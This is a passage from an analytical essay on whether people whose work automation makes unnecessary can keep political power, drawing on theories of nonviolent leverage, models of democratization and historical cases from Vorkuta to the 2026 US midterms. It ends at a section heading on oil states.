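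Some states have protected local power instead. A South Dakota law of March 2026 prohibits the state from overriding local limits on data centers (Haiar, 2026, *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*). Pennsylvania's governor ordered in August that data centers must have local approval before receiving state permits, which gives towns a veto in a state where they can't adopt a moratorium (McGuireWoods, 2026). Politicians have a clear reason to side with residents. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that voters had favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local measures decided by November 4. A town's power to refuse a data center therefore depends on state officials who want its residents' votes.

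## Groups whose labor was not needed, and their appeals to third parties

People who have no vote, no job and no way to block anything important have to find someone the government needs and get that person to act for them.

### Summy's thesis

The nonviolence scholar Ralph Summy studied what unarmed people can do against an extremely ruthless opponent. Sharp wrote about rulers depending on their subjects in general, but Summy asked which people a ruler needs. He argued that nonviolent action works through dependence, so a ruler can be as ruthless toward people he needs nothing from as toward people he considers less than human. Summy found that in most cases of great brutality, the ruler had no material need for the victims and also considered them subhuman.

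Summy's remedy was indirect dependence, in which resisters who supply nothing their opponent needs appeal to, or coerce, a third party that has ties to both sides. The Dutch researcher Alex Schmid reached a similar conclusion in a 1985 study of whether nonviolent resistance could defend the Netherlands against a Soviet invasion. One of his ten conditions was that the attacker must depend to some extent on the defenders or on one of their allies. Schmid judged the Soviet Union economically invulnerable and closed to persuasion, and concluded that only military power could match it. Martin and Varney point out that the Soviet Union then collapsed largely without outside pressure, so even careful observers can misjudge how secure a regime is.

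### Galtung's great chain of nonviolence

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a similar idea in 1989 but gave a different reason for it. Gandhi had hoped that suffering would change an opponent's heart. Galtung argued that it often fails to do so because the opponent is too socially distant from the victims to see them as people like himself. He thought that groups identifying partly with both sides could close the gap. The victims win over people slightly closer to power than they are, who win over others closer still, until the message reaches someone the ruler will listen to. Galtung called this the great chain of nonviolence.

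Gandhi's salt campaign of 1930 shows the difference between direct and indirect persuasion. The historian Thomas Weber examined whether the protesters' suffering softened the policemen who beat them, and found that the beatings got worse. The campaign succeeded with a more distant audience. Webb Miller, a reporter for the United Press news agency, described the disciplined marchers to readers around the world and contradicted the British claim that they were faking their injuries.

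A more extreme case comes from Berlin in 1943, where the Gestapo arrested Jewish men married to non-Jewish women. The wives protested in the street for days, and the Gestapo released the men. Historians dispute whether it had planned to deport them, but the regime had more reason to worry about angry German wives in wartime than about Jews it meant to murder. Most German Jews had no relatives who could protect them this way.

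Summy and Galtung disagree about what an intermediary must provide. If the problem is social distance, a journalist or a relative who makes the victims seem human may be enough. If the problem is that the ruler needs nothing from the victims, the intermediary must also have something the ruler needs. They also disagree about who counts as an intermediary. Galtung counts American citizens and soldiers as intermediaries between the US government and the Vietnamese, while Summy places them among the oppressed.

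Galtung also warned that the people in the middle may gain the most. Indian independence benefited the Indian elite far more than the poor. He argued that the poor would have to repeat the struggle, this time against their former allies.

### Vorkuta and Vietnam

Vorkuta was a complex of coal mines and prison camps in the Soviet Arctic. In the summer of 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, prisoners there stopped working. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Vorkuta held 56,000 prisoners at the time, and the strike spread to four of its thirteen camps, each with 3,000 to 4,000 inmates. That makes 12,000 to 16,000 strikers, and they held out for about two weeks. Summy's figures of 250,000 strikers and more than three months are far too high.

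Summy was interested in the guards. Sympathetic Russian soldiers carried leaflets between the camps, so commanders replaced them with troops who spoke no Russian. Officials from Moscow offered small concessions, which the prisoners rejected. On August 1 one of the officials shot a prisoners' leader, and troops attacked the crowd.

The state needed the prisoners' labor, since they dug coal, and officials gave speeches to the strikers about how important their work was to the economy. The strike won some improvements, such as more letters home and the removal of numbers from uniforms, and a report in the CIA's *Soviet Concentration Camps in the Vorkuta Area* attributes a change in prisoners' pay to a strike that summer. Vorkuta is therefore better evidence for direct dependence than for a chain. It does show how easily a government can break a chain by replacing the people in the middle with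 others whom the victims can't talk to, and replacing them with machines would have the same effect.

The Vietnam War fits Summy's thesis better. The US government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists and their supporters, but it did need things from American opponents of the war. It needed their votes, a disciplined army at the front, order at home, and a younger generation that accepted its values. Summy thought that pressure on these points ended the war.

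However, the Vietnamese also fought. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, and without those deaths far fewer Americans might have demanded that it end. Young men who resisted the draft were protecting themselves too, and Summy doubted that Americans acted out of compassion for the two million Vietnamese killed. The case therefore provides little evidence about what an unarmed group could achieve by appealing to foreigners who risk nothing.

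### The US civil rights movement

Summy argued that Black Southerners had very little direct leverage over the white officials who governed the South, and none over the region's poor whites. King's organization and student activists exposed the violence of segregation, which horrified white liberals in the North. Those liberals joined Northern Black citizens in pressing the national government, and Congress and the federal courts then forced the South to change.

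Young and Luders, by contrast, emphasize the harm that boycotts and sit-ins did to Southern merchants. When students began sitting in at the Woolworth store in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960, the store refused to serve them. It gave in that July after losing about $200,000 in business, without an order from Northern voters or a federal judge.

In the Montgomery, Alabama, bus boycott, passengers' leverage over the bus company was not enough to end segregation on the buses. About three-quarters of the city's bus passengers were Black, and nearly all of them stayed off the buses for more than a year, beginning in December 1955. By the following spring the bus company was ready to stop separating passengers by race, but city officials went to court to prevent it. The boycott ended only after the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses.

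Summy therefore underestimated what Black customers could do to a business, but he was right that they had much less power over elected officials. Merchants could press those officials, so the merchants were also a link in the chain. Boycotters influenced merchants by cutting their income rather than appealing to their conscience. This fits Summy's definition, which includes coercing third parties as well as appealing to them.

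The countryside is a closer comparison with automation. Machines were replacing Black field hands in those years, and by the end of the 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton. A landowner who no longer needed his sharecroppers could punish them with little loss to himself. In Fayette County, Tennessee, white landowners began evicting Black farmers who had registered to vote, and many families spent the winter of 1960 in tents. The farmers could not have won by refusing to work for landowners who were already evicting them. The US Justice Department sued the landowners, who agreed in 1962 to stop. Here the chain worked almost exactly as Summy described, but only because the federal government had the authority and a political reason to intervene.

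### Black South Africans and Palestinians

The best-known comparison between a group whose labor was needed and one whose labor was not is Mona Younis's *Liberation and Democratization* (2000). Younis asked why the African National Congress (ANC) achieved majority rule in South Africa in 1994 while the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) did not achieve a state. According to a review by the historian Peter Limb, published by South African History Online, her answer is that settlers in South Africa brought the people already living there into the economy as workers, while settlers in Palestine mostly excluded them. As a result, she argues, Palestinians never developed a labor movement with comparable power.

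Greenstein (2024), in *Israel, the Apartheid Analogy, and the Labor Question*, describes how white South Africans relied on Black workers in mines, farms, factories and homes. Under apartheid, the government tried to use this labor without giving the workers political rights, by making them commute from areas set aside for them. The system broke up families, kept workers from gaining skills and required expensive policing of people's movements. By the late 1970s, many white business and political leaders had concluded that the system was bad for their own prosperity. Meanwhile, Black workers were building unions that could stop production.

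Jewish settlers in Palestine tried from early on to build an economy that did not rely on Arab labor. After the war of 1948, in which most Palestinians in what became Israel fled or were expelled, Jewish immigrants took over their neighborhoods and much of their work. Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, and for about twenty years Palestinians from there commuted to low-paid jobs in Israeli construction, farming and sanitation. In 1987 they began the first intifada, an uprising that consisted mostly of strikes, boycotts and stone-throwing. Israel closed the territories more and more often, and workers from Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, along with large numbers of Jewish immigrants from the former Soviet Union, helped replace the Palestinian workers.

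More than 150,000 Palestinians worked in Israel and its settlements before October 2023, so Greenstein's claim that Palestinian labor has practically disappeared from Israel goes too far. Israel barred most of these workers after the Hamas attack that month. Construction slowed sharply, and the government recruited workers from India and other countries. Replacing the Palestinian workers took time and money, but the government was willing to accept that, which suggests that the workers could have won little by striking.

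Much else differed between the two countries:

- **Demography.** White South Africans were a small minority and could not hope to become anything else. Greenstein argues that most of them eventually accepted a bargain in which they gave up political power and kept their prosperity. Most Israeli Jews consider a Jewish majority essential to their safety, so equal votes for all Palestinians would cost them something they are much less willing to give up.
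- **Territory.** The ANC wanted equal rights in one country. Israelis and Palestinians are two national movements that claim the same land, and many on both sides want separate states.
- **Violence.** Many Israelis say that Palestinian groups long sought to destroy Israel and killed civilians to do it, including hundreds in suicide bombings in the early 2000s and most of the roughly 1,200 people killed on October 7, 2023. They see closures and work bans as protection. Palestinians answer that Israel has ruled the West Bank by military force since 1967, settled its own citizens there, and met even a largely unarmed uprising with beatings and gunfire. Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack killed tens of thousands of Palestinians.
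- **Outside support.** Foreign banks refused to renew loans to South Africa in 1985, and the US Congress imposed sanctions the next year. Israel has received billions of dollars in American military aid annually for decades.

Younis considers demography, foreign support and the strength of the state insufficient as explanations, because they depend partly on how successful a movement already is. Her argument is most convincing for foreign support. Greenstein likewise argues that the ANC won allies abroad because it could claim to lead a mass movement at home, and ZNetwork's *The Two Apartheids* calls boycotts and sanctions an auxiliary force. Her argument is less convincing for demography, since white South Africans were a minority however well the ANC organized. Limb finds Younis's theory persuasive but criticizes her for never defining "elite" or "class", and for leaving out culture and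 personalities. The missing definitions matter because her explanation depends on which class led each movement.

Some evidence from South Africa also counts against a simple labor explanation. In 1987 about 300,000 Black miners struck for three weeks, in one of the largest strikes in the country's history. The mining companies dismissed about 50,000 of them, and the union ended the strike without winning the raise it had demanded. South Africa needed Black labor as a whole, but employers could replace many individual workers with unemployed people. The wider movement also used other methods. Zunes's *Power of Nonviolent Action in Conflict Zones* credits strikes, boycotts and alternative institutions with making apartheid unworkable, and Africa Is Country's *Apartheid of a special type* (2022) describes protests in schools and townships alongside the unions.

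The two countries differ in too many ways to tell how much of the outcome was due to labor, but comparing them shows that a government can choose how much it depends on a group. Israel's leaders wanted a Jewish majority and a Jewish working class, and the uprising gave them another reason to stop relying on Palestinian workers. Similarly, a government that expects trouble from its workers may pay for machines even if they cost more than the workers do.

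### The Israeli link in the Palestinian chain

Galtung developed his idea partly with the Palestinians in mind. He thought Israelis who protested on their behalf would affect soldiers and voters more than Palestinians could. Andrew Rigby tested this in *Links in the Chain*, a chapter on the Israeli peace movement.

Some of the evidence supports Galtung. In 1982, after a Lebanese militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, a reported 400,000 people demonstrated in Tel Aviv. The government agreed to an inquiry, and Ariel Sharon had to give up the defense ministry. Unlike the victims, the demonstrators could vote in Israel. Israeli protesters could also take risks that Palestinians could not. A founder of one small group that demonstrated in the West Bank explained that the army would not kill the group's members because they were Jews.

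But intermediaries decide how far to go. Peace Now, the largest Israeli peace organization, opposed new settlements but refused to support reservists who would not serve in Lebanon or the occupied territories. About 2,500 reservists signed a petition against serving in Lebanon, and the army put roughly 160 on trial. Soldiers were among the people the government needed most, so Peace Now turned down what may have been the movement's strongest form of leverage. It wanted to remain acceptable to mainstream Israelis, and its supporters were reluctant to appear disloyal.

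Publicity also had limits. In January 1986 more than a hundred Israelis and foreigners helped Palestinian villagers plant olive seedlings to replace trees that Israel had uprooted. Soldiers began pulling up the seedlings, but an officer then agreed to leave them until a court ruled. By the next day someone had removed them all. The villagers were still without trees after Israeli television reported the story.

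The intifada helped bring about the 1993 agreement in which Israel recognized the PLO and accepted limited Palestinian self-rule, but it did not end the occupation.

### Who the target would still need

An appeal to third parties gives a group leverage only if it reaches, directly or through others, someone the target needs. Winning the sympathy of a million people achieves little if the ruler can ignore all of them. Some groups can avoid this problem by obstructing, as the Argentine piqueteros did. The rest depend on people the target needs, and it is unclear who those people would be if nobody's productive labor were needed.

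Voters are the most obvious third party to appeal to, as long as the government has to win elections. Suppose a group without the vote runs a campaign that reaches a fifth of a country's 10 million voters, and a tenth of those it reaches switch from the governing party to its main rival. Those 200,000 voters are 2% of the total, and their switch cuts the government's lead by four percentage points. A government three points ahead would lose, while one ten points ahead could ignore the campaign. Each additional step between the group and the government weakens the effect, because only some of the people who hear the message will act on it.

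People whose labor is not needed could appeal to soldiers and police, who could have leverage over the government until machines replace them. Owners of automated firms might also have leverage if the government relied on their taxes or technology, but they would have to care about people who are neither their workers nor, perhaps, their customers. Foreign governments have leverage when they supply loans, weapons, chips or markets. South Africa needed foreign loans, and Israel needs American weapons. A state with its own automated industry and secure supplies of energy and materials would need much less from abroad.

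Finally, the official making the decision may be moved by the victims' situation, in which case no one has to threaten him with a loss. This is closer to what Gandhi hoped for, and it can work even if no one is needed. But it depends on who holds office, and a successor may feel differently.

### Whether moral concern can do without leverage

An objection to Summy is that people often help others they need nothing from. The campaign against slavery in the British Empire is a common example. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade, and few of them can have expected to gain personally. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

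Abolition is an imperfect test because planters needed the work of the enslaved, who could also resist. As many as 60,000 joined a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which persuaded some in Britain that slavery could not last. Before the election of 1832, Parliament gave many more men the vote, and abolitionists asked candidates to promise their support. Moral concern led Britons to oppose slavery, but Parliament had more reason to listen once more of them could vote. The settlement also supports Galtung's warning. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

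Animals are a cleaner test of whether moral concern can protect a group without leverage, since they can't organize, vote or negotiate. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. The European Union has banned the most cramped cages for laying hens since 2012, and in 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters approved minimum space requirements for farm animals. These laws cost consumers money and gave them little in return, which suggests that moral concern can be enough to win some protection. Even so, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after living in conditions that most voters would find disturbing. Public concern has mostly led to changes that add little to the price of food.

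People without work might do better than farm animals because they can speak for themselves and nobody would profit from eating or caging them. If machines made food and housing very cheap, a little goodwill among those in power could be enough to keep everyone fed. Goodwill is less likely to give people a say when they want something those in power oppose, such as a share of the land or control of the machines.

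## Whether the vote keeps its force without economic leverage

People whose labor nobody needs do not have to rely entirely on goodwill if they can vote. Voters, unlike strikers, do not have to withhold anything, and a surgeon's ballot counts the same as that of someone who has never had a job. But an election removes a government only if the losers leave office. President Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia lost an election in December 2016 and rejected the result. He left the country the following month, only after West African troops had crossed the border.

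How people got the vote is a separate question from what keeps it effective. Workers may have won the vote by frightening the rich, but it may remain effective today for other reasons, such as habit, independent courts or an army that obeys whoever wins the election. In that case, workers could lose their economic leverage and still have an effective vote.

### Why an elite might share power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish two kinds of political power in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of democracy. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force. De jure power is what political institutions assign to it, as when an election puts a party in office. They argue that elites extend the vote when citizens have de facto power that may not last.

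In the simplest version, a small elite governs, and the citizens cannot vote but can sometimes revolt. A revolt permanently destroys part of the country's output, and the citizens share the rest. They prefer revolt to getting no concessions when:

Elite's share of income > share of output that a revolt would destroy

In a country that produces 100 units a year, split equally between the elite and the citizens, a revolt that destroyed 42 units and left the citizens the rest would raise their income from 50 units to 58. If it destroyed 60, they would get only 40 and would be better off not revolting.

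The elite can repress the citizens, let them vote or promise to share its income with them. A promise is easy to make but hard to believe, because citizens can threaten revolt only now and then, for instance during an economic crisis, and the elite has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving citizens the vote is more believable because they will then set the taxes themselves.

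In the example, let the threat arise in half of all years, and let repression cost the elite 25 units in each of those years. If the citizens could vote, they would take 10 units a year from the elite in taxes. The elite has to choose one policy for good. Ignoring any output that taxes waste, the average yearly results are:

| Elite's choice | Citizens get | Elite gets | Would the citizens revolt? |
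|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pay 10 whenever they threaten revolt | 55 | 45 | Yes, since revolt would give them 58 |
| Repression | 50 | 37.5 | They cannot |
| Democracy | 60 | 40 | No |

A revolt would leave the elite with nothing, so it chooses democracy. If automation raised the elite's share to 80, voters would have more to gain from taxing it and might take 40 units a year. Democracy would again leave the elite 40, but repression would leave it 67.5, so it would choose repression. Cheaper repression has the same effect even if the elite's share stays at 50. If drones cut the cost from 25 units to 5, repression would leave the elite 47.5, more than the 40 it would keep under democracy.

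Acemoglu's lecture *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019) shows algebraically that, in general, the larger the elite's share, the more it will pay to avoid democracy. Democracy therefore emerges at moderate levels of inequality. Where inequality is low, citizens have little reason to revolt, and where it is very high, as in South Africa under apartheid, the elite has too much to lose.

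The citizens in this model threaten to revolt, not to strike, so they can have power even if nobody needs their work. Losing their jobs could make the threat more frequent. In their original article, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people are readier to revolt in a recession because they have less to lose. People without work would be in that position all the time. But the model assumes that a revolt always succeeds if citizens attempt it at the right moment. Automated policing would make such moments rarer, so people could be less likely to win even if they had more reason to revolt.

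Acemoglu and Robinson expect factory owners to be less willing than landowners to use force, partly because unrest does more damage to a business that relies on workers' cooperation. Owners whose machines ran without workers would have less reason to avoid force.

Citizens of rich democracies already have the vote, so the theory's account of coups is more relevant to them. An elite that loses 10 units a year to voters would need ten years to recover the cost of a 100-unit coup, but only two and a half years if it loses 40 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson give two reasons why democracies often survive anyway. Parties, unions and other organizations that developed around elections will fight to keep them, and an elected government usually has more control over the army than citizens had before democracy. Both defenses could outlast the need for labor, but unions probably would not. Verfassungsblog's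 *Democracy and Work* (2025) puts membership at only 12% of British workers already.

### The threat of revolt in 1832

Economists have tested the theory most closely on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Before it passed, at most 3% of English people could vote. In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began the Swing riots, a wave of arson, extortion and machine-breaking that spread across much of the country.

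Many of the rioters were losing work to machines. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found riots in 26.1% of parishes that had threshing machines and 13.6% of those that did not. To check that the machines were the cause, they compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and how much wheat a parish grew depended partly on its soil. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to how discontented their laborers were, and they also had fewer riots. Parishes near manufacturing towns were calmer too, probably because laborers there could find other work.

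In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck examined how the riots affected the general election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Pro-reform candidates won more seats where there had been more riots, even after accounting for how the constituency had voted before. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains by the most cautious estimate, and all of them by other methods. The riots probably changed people's votes, because the number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots.

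But the rioters did not get the vote. The army put down the riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, though most escaped execution. Although the threat of revolution had come from people who had lost their place in the economy, the act mainly helped men with some property. It raised the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population, and most farm laborers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, had said openly that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and for that he needed only to win over the middle class.

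Fear of revolt explains less of what happened in Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved an early version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared how members from different places voted. Riots in the countryside made no difference and violence in the towns made some, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their area stood to gain seats. The two findings are compatible, because rural riots may have frightened the voters who saw them while politicians in London paid more attention to petitions. Together they suggest that an organized public can win political rights partly by persuasion, even from an elite that most people cannot vote out.

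### Other routes to the vote

Evidence from many countries supports a link between the threat of revolt and the extension of the vote to poorer men. Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) uses worldwide data going back to the first representative institutions and concludes that governments extended the vote to lower classes in response to revolutionary threats. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for Europe between 1820 and 1938. It treats revolutionary events in neighboring countries as a source of fear independent of a country's own politics.

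Women mostly got the vote in a different way. *Conquered or Granted?* attributes this to electoral calculation, which Teele (2020) explains in *Women & the Vote*. In 44% of the countries that enfranchised women, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. In these countries, politicians facing close competition supported reform if they expected women to vote for their party. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their theory better explains how men got the vote.

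A group can therefore gain political rights without threatening anyone, as long as rival parties already compete for votes. This competition also gives parties a reason to protect the vote of people without jobs, since each party would lose supporters if they could not vote. But a party that expects to lose among the unemployed has a reason to restrict their vote.

### Mass armies and political rights

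Rulers also shared power with people they needed as soldiers. The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that elites conceded political rights when they needed large numbers of ordinary people to fight a war. Ancient Athens relied on poor citizens to row its warships, and those citizens could vote in its assembly. Many European kings fought almost constantly before 1800 but gave peasants no say, because they could hire armies or raise them with landowners' help.

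Technology has changed how many soldiers a state needs. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew much larger once railroads could move and feed them. Armies shrank again in the late twentieth century, as missiles and other precise weapons let states destroy distant targets with fewer people.

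The end of the mass army is a partial test of whether people keep their rights after the need that helped create those rights has gone. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, France ended compulsory service in 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the people it no longer drafted. But those people were still useful as workers, and states may need them as soldiers again. Latvia and Croatia have brought back the draft since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

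People might also keep a right but get less from it. Scheve and Stasavage have argued elsewhere that governments taxed the rich most heavily when they were sending large numbers of other people to war. The top US income tax rate was 94% at the end of the Second World War and is 37% now. The timing only partly fits their argument, because the rate was still 70% in 1980, seven years after the draft ended.

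### Why rich democracies rarely collapse

History gives some reason for optimism. In a 1997 article, Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975, when its income per person was about $6,000 in 1985 prices. Democracies in poor countries often fell. One explanation is that people who lose an election in a rich country still live well, so they risk little by waiting for the next election and a great deal by fighting. If this is right, automation could make democracy safer by making everyone richer, even if few people worked.

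Nearly all the rich democracies in this record also needed most of their citizens' work, so we cannot tell from it whether wealth or need protected them. Average income also doesn't show how income is distributed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, democracy is at greater risk in a very rich country where owners get 80% of the income than in a poorer one that shares its income more evenly. Przeworski and Limongi also counted only the end of democracy, not its erosion in places like Hungary and Turkey, where elected leaders weakened courts and the press while continuing to hold elections.

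### Pensioners

Retired people are the clearest example of voters who do little paid work. About 18% of people in Europe and North America are 65 or over, and they are more likely to vote than the young. Vlandas argues in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* that older voters have become so powerful that governments neglect economic growth to please them. Vlandas calls the result "gerontonomia", an economy with secure pensions and low inflation but too little spending on education and childcare.

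Part of the evidence comes from Vlandas and Abel Bojar's study of 65 elections in more than 25 countries. Pensioners were less likely to vote for the governing party when inflation was high, but not when unemployment was high. Countries with older populations also spend more on pensions, though not necessarily more on each pensioner. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth, and 2.5%.

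Alexander-Shaw, in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, replies that the British evidence is mixed. Six in ten people over 65 name the economy as an important problem facing the country. Four in ten pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions. Older people therefore do not vote as a single bloc, and many care about younger generations. But Alexander-Shaw agrees that they can defend a specific interest. In 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May proposed that people pay for care in old age partly out of the value of their homes, and the proposal contributed to the loss of her majority. The disagreement is mainly about whether older voters damage the economy, and much less about whether they can hurt a government.

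From 2016 to 2020 Britain froze most working-age benefits while prices rose, but kept the triple lock for pensioners. Economic need is a poor explanation for the difference, because the economy hardly needed a retired 75-year-old more than an unemployed 30-year-old. Pensioners vote more, and other voters tend to think pensioners deserve their money. People who lost their jobs to machines could vote at the same rate as pensioners, but they would also have to persuade others that they deserved support.

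A less encouraging explanation for pensioners' political power is that workers protect them. Almost every worker expects to retire, and many have retired parents, so a government that cuts pensions also angers people with jobs. If so, pensioners owe part of their power to workers, and that support would be missing in a country where hardly anyone worked.

Governments often cut future pensions and spare people who have already retired. This suggests that pensioners have power of their own, because if pensions were protected mainly by workers defending their own future benefits, those benefits should be the hardest to cut. In 2023 France raised its minimum pension age from 62 to 64 despite months of strikes, and existing pensioners kept what they had. Later events also suggest that voting had more effect than striking. President Emmanuel Macron's allies lost seats in an early election in 2024,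 and in late 2025 a minority government suspended the increase to win the support of Socialist members of parliament.

Pensioners still have advantages that the unemployed may lack. Many own their homes, and most paid into the pension system for decades. Workers pay for today's pensions because they expect the next generation to pay for theirs, whereas the owner of an automated factory would expect no such return for taxes that supported the unemployed. But pensioners are a minority of voters, and people without jobs might become a large majority.

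### The state's dependence on investors

Even a large majority may not get the policy it votes for, because governments need lenders and investors. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms that foreign creditors had set for a new loan. The banks had already closed to stop depositors from emptying them. About a week after the vote, the government accepted terms at least as harsh, including further pension cuts.

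The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described a quieter version of this in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a government raises taxes or tightens rules, companies may invest less because they expect lower profits. People lose their jobs and blame the government. Politicians learn to avoid such policies, so companies do not need to threaten anyone or agree on a plan.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this reasoning with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government can tax owners heavily without discouraging investment if it taxes only what they take out for themselves. Suppose the tax rate is 50% and companies can deduct whatever they invest. A $10 million machine then costs its owner $5 million after tax, and the owner keeps half of what it earns, so the rate of return is the same as without the tax. But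 owners who expect such a tax have a reason to take their money out before it takes effect, so in this model voters face the greatest danger between winning the election and passing the law.

Automation could increase the government's dependence on investors. As wages shrink, taxes on a few companies have to replace taxes on millions of workers. If ten companies each paid 5% of a government's revenue, losing one would cost as much as losing a large city's taxes. The government might also rely on the same companies' AI systems to run its offices and defend the country, so a supplier could threaten to withdraw those systems as well as its money. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI has concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in controlling its regulators, and that this may strain democracy unless governments gradually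 adopt new policies.

There are also reasons to expect less dependence. In Lindblom's account, a fall in investment hurts the government because it puts voters out of work. If automated factories employed hardly anyone, few voters would lose their jobs when a company left, and voters would care mainly about the lost revenue. Data centers and power plants are also hard to move once built, although the company can run its software elsewhere and report its profits in another country.

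In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, owners who can move their money abroad have little to fear from democracy, because voters cannot tax them much. Voters can tax buildings and machines that cannot leave the country more heavily, but this gives their owners more to gain from a coup. For the vote to remain effective, voters would have to be able to tax the machines and prevent their owners from using force.

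Governments can strengthen their position by acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, which reduced the reward for moving profits abroad. But in 2025, after pressure from the United States, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from important parts of the tax.

### AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

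The US congressional elections of November 2026 tested whether voters could defy a rich industry while most of them still had jobs. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

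To prepare for the campaign, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million in 2025 into Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict regulation of AI. Supporters of regulation also raised money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one group. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those that favored safety rules did well.

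Transformer also concluded that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Most of the Democrats' gains are therefore weak evidence of what Americans want done about AI. The local measures are better evidence, since voters backed tighter controls on data centers in almost all of them. The campaign groups' results suggest that money buys less influence when the public already has a strong opinion, but supporters of regulation had money too.

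The new Congress still has to turn votes into law. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before. But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Companies can also lobby over the details long after most voters have stopped paying attention. The election shows that voters can defeat the candidates a rich industry prefers while they still do most of the country's work and pay most of its taxes.

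### Whether rights won now can bind later governments

People who expect to lose leverage have a reason to use it soon, and to ask for lasting power rather than a payment. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a speaker for the Chartist movement, which wanted the vote for all working men, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question". Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Stephens was right to demand the vote rather than just dinner. Workers with the vote could demand dinner every year instead of getting it once.

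An elite that sees workers' leverage fading has a reason to hold out rather than grant the vote. In the earlier example, repression cost the elite 25 units in each year of threat, and democracy cost it 10 units every year. If the elite knew that the threat would end after three more years, repression would cost it 75 units in total, less than eight years of democracy. People without the vote may therefore find it harder to win the vote once it is clear that machines will soon replace them. Citizens of democracies are better placed because they already have the vote and can use it to pass laws.

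Whether those laws would bind later governments depends on who enforces them. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution barred the states from denying anyone the vote because of race. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South, white officials kept them from the polls with violence, taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment's text had not changed and white landowners still needed Black workers, but neither protected Black citizens' vote.

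Entrenched rules can last when the people they protect keep some power. The Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990 but left a constitution that favored conservative rural areas in elections and let the military block some decisions. He remained head of the army until 1998, so the rules had military backing for the first eight years. Chileans removed most of the military's privileges only in 2005 and replaced the electoral system in 2015.

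The effect of a guarantee also depends on whether it promises a fixed sum or a share of public revenue. Suppose a constitution promised every adult $12,000 a year when output per person was $90,000, so that the payment equaled about 13% of output per person. If automation then raised output per person tenfold and the payment stayed the same, it would equal only 1.3%. People would be no poorer than before, but the owners would have become far wealthier than them and better able to finance campaigns. A payment set as a fixed share of public revenue would grow with the economy.

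A government that commands an automated army could ignore either guarantee. Voters therefore have to settle who controls those forces before they settle how much money everyone should receive, and they have to do so while a president who defied the law would still need human soldiers.

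## What oil states show about voting and protest

Some governments are already funded by income that most of their citizens do not help produce. A few thousand people can run oil fields that pay for a whole state. Oil exporters are therefore the closest available test of whether votes and protests still work when a government needs little from the public.

Economists of the early twentieth century used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to foreign governments. In a 1970 study of Iran, Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Rent here means income beyond the cost of production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, the rent is $60. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added two conditions. The rents must go directly to the state, and only a few people can take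 part in earning them, while the majority distribute or spend the money. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, contrasted states that allocate such income with states that have to tax what their people produce.

### How oil money could weaken the public

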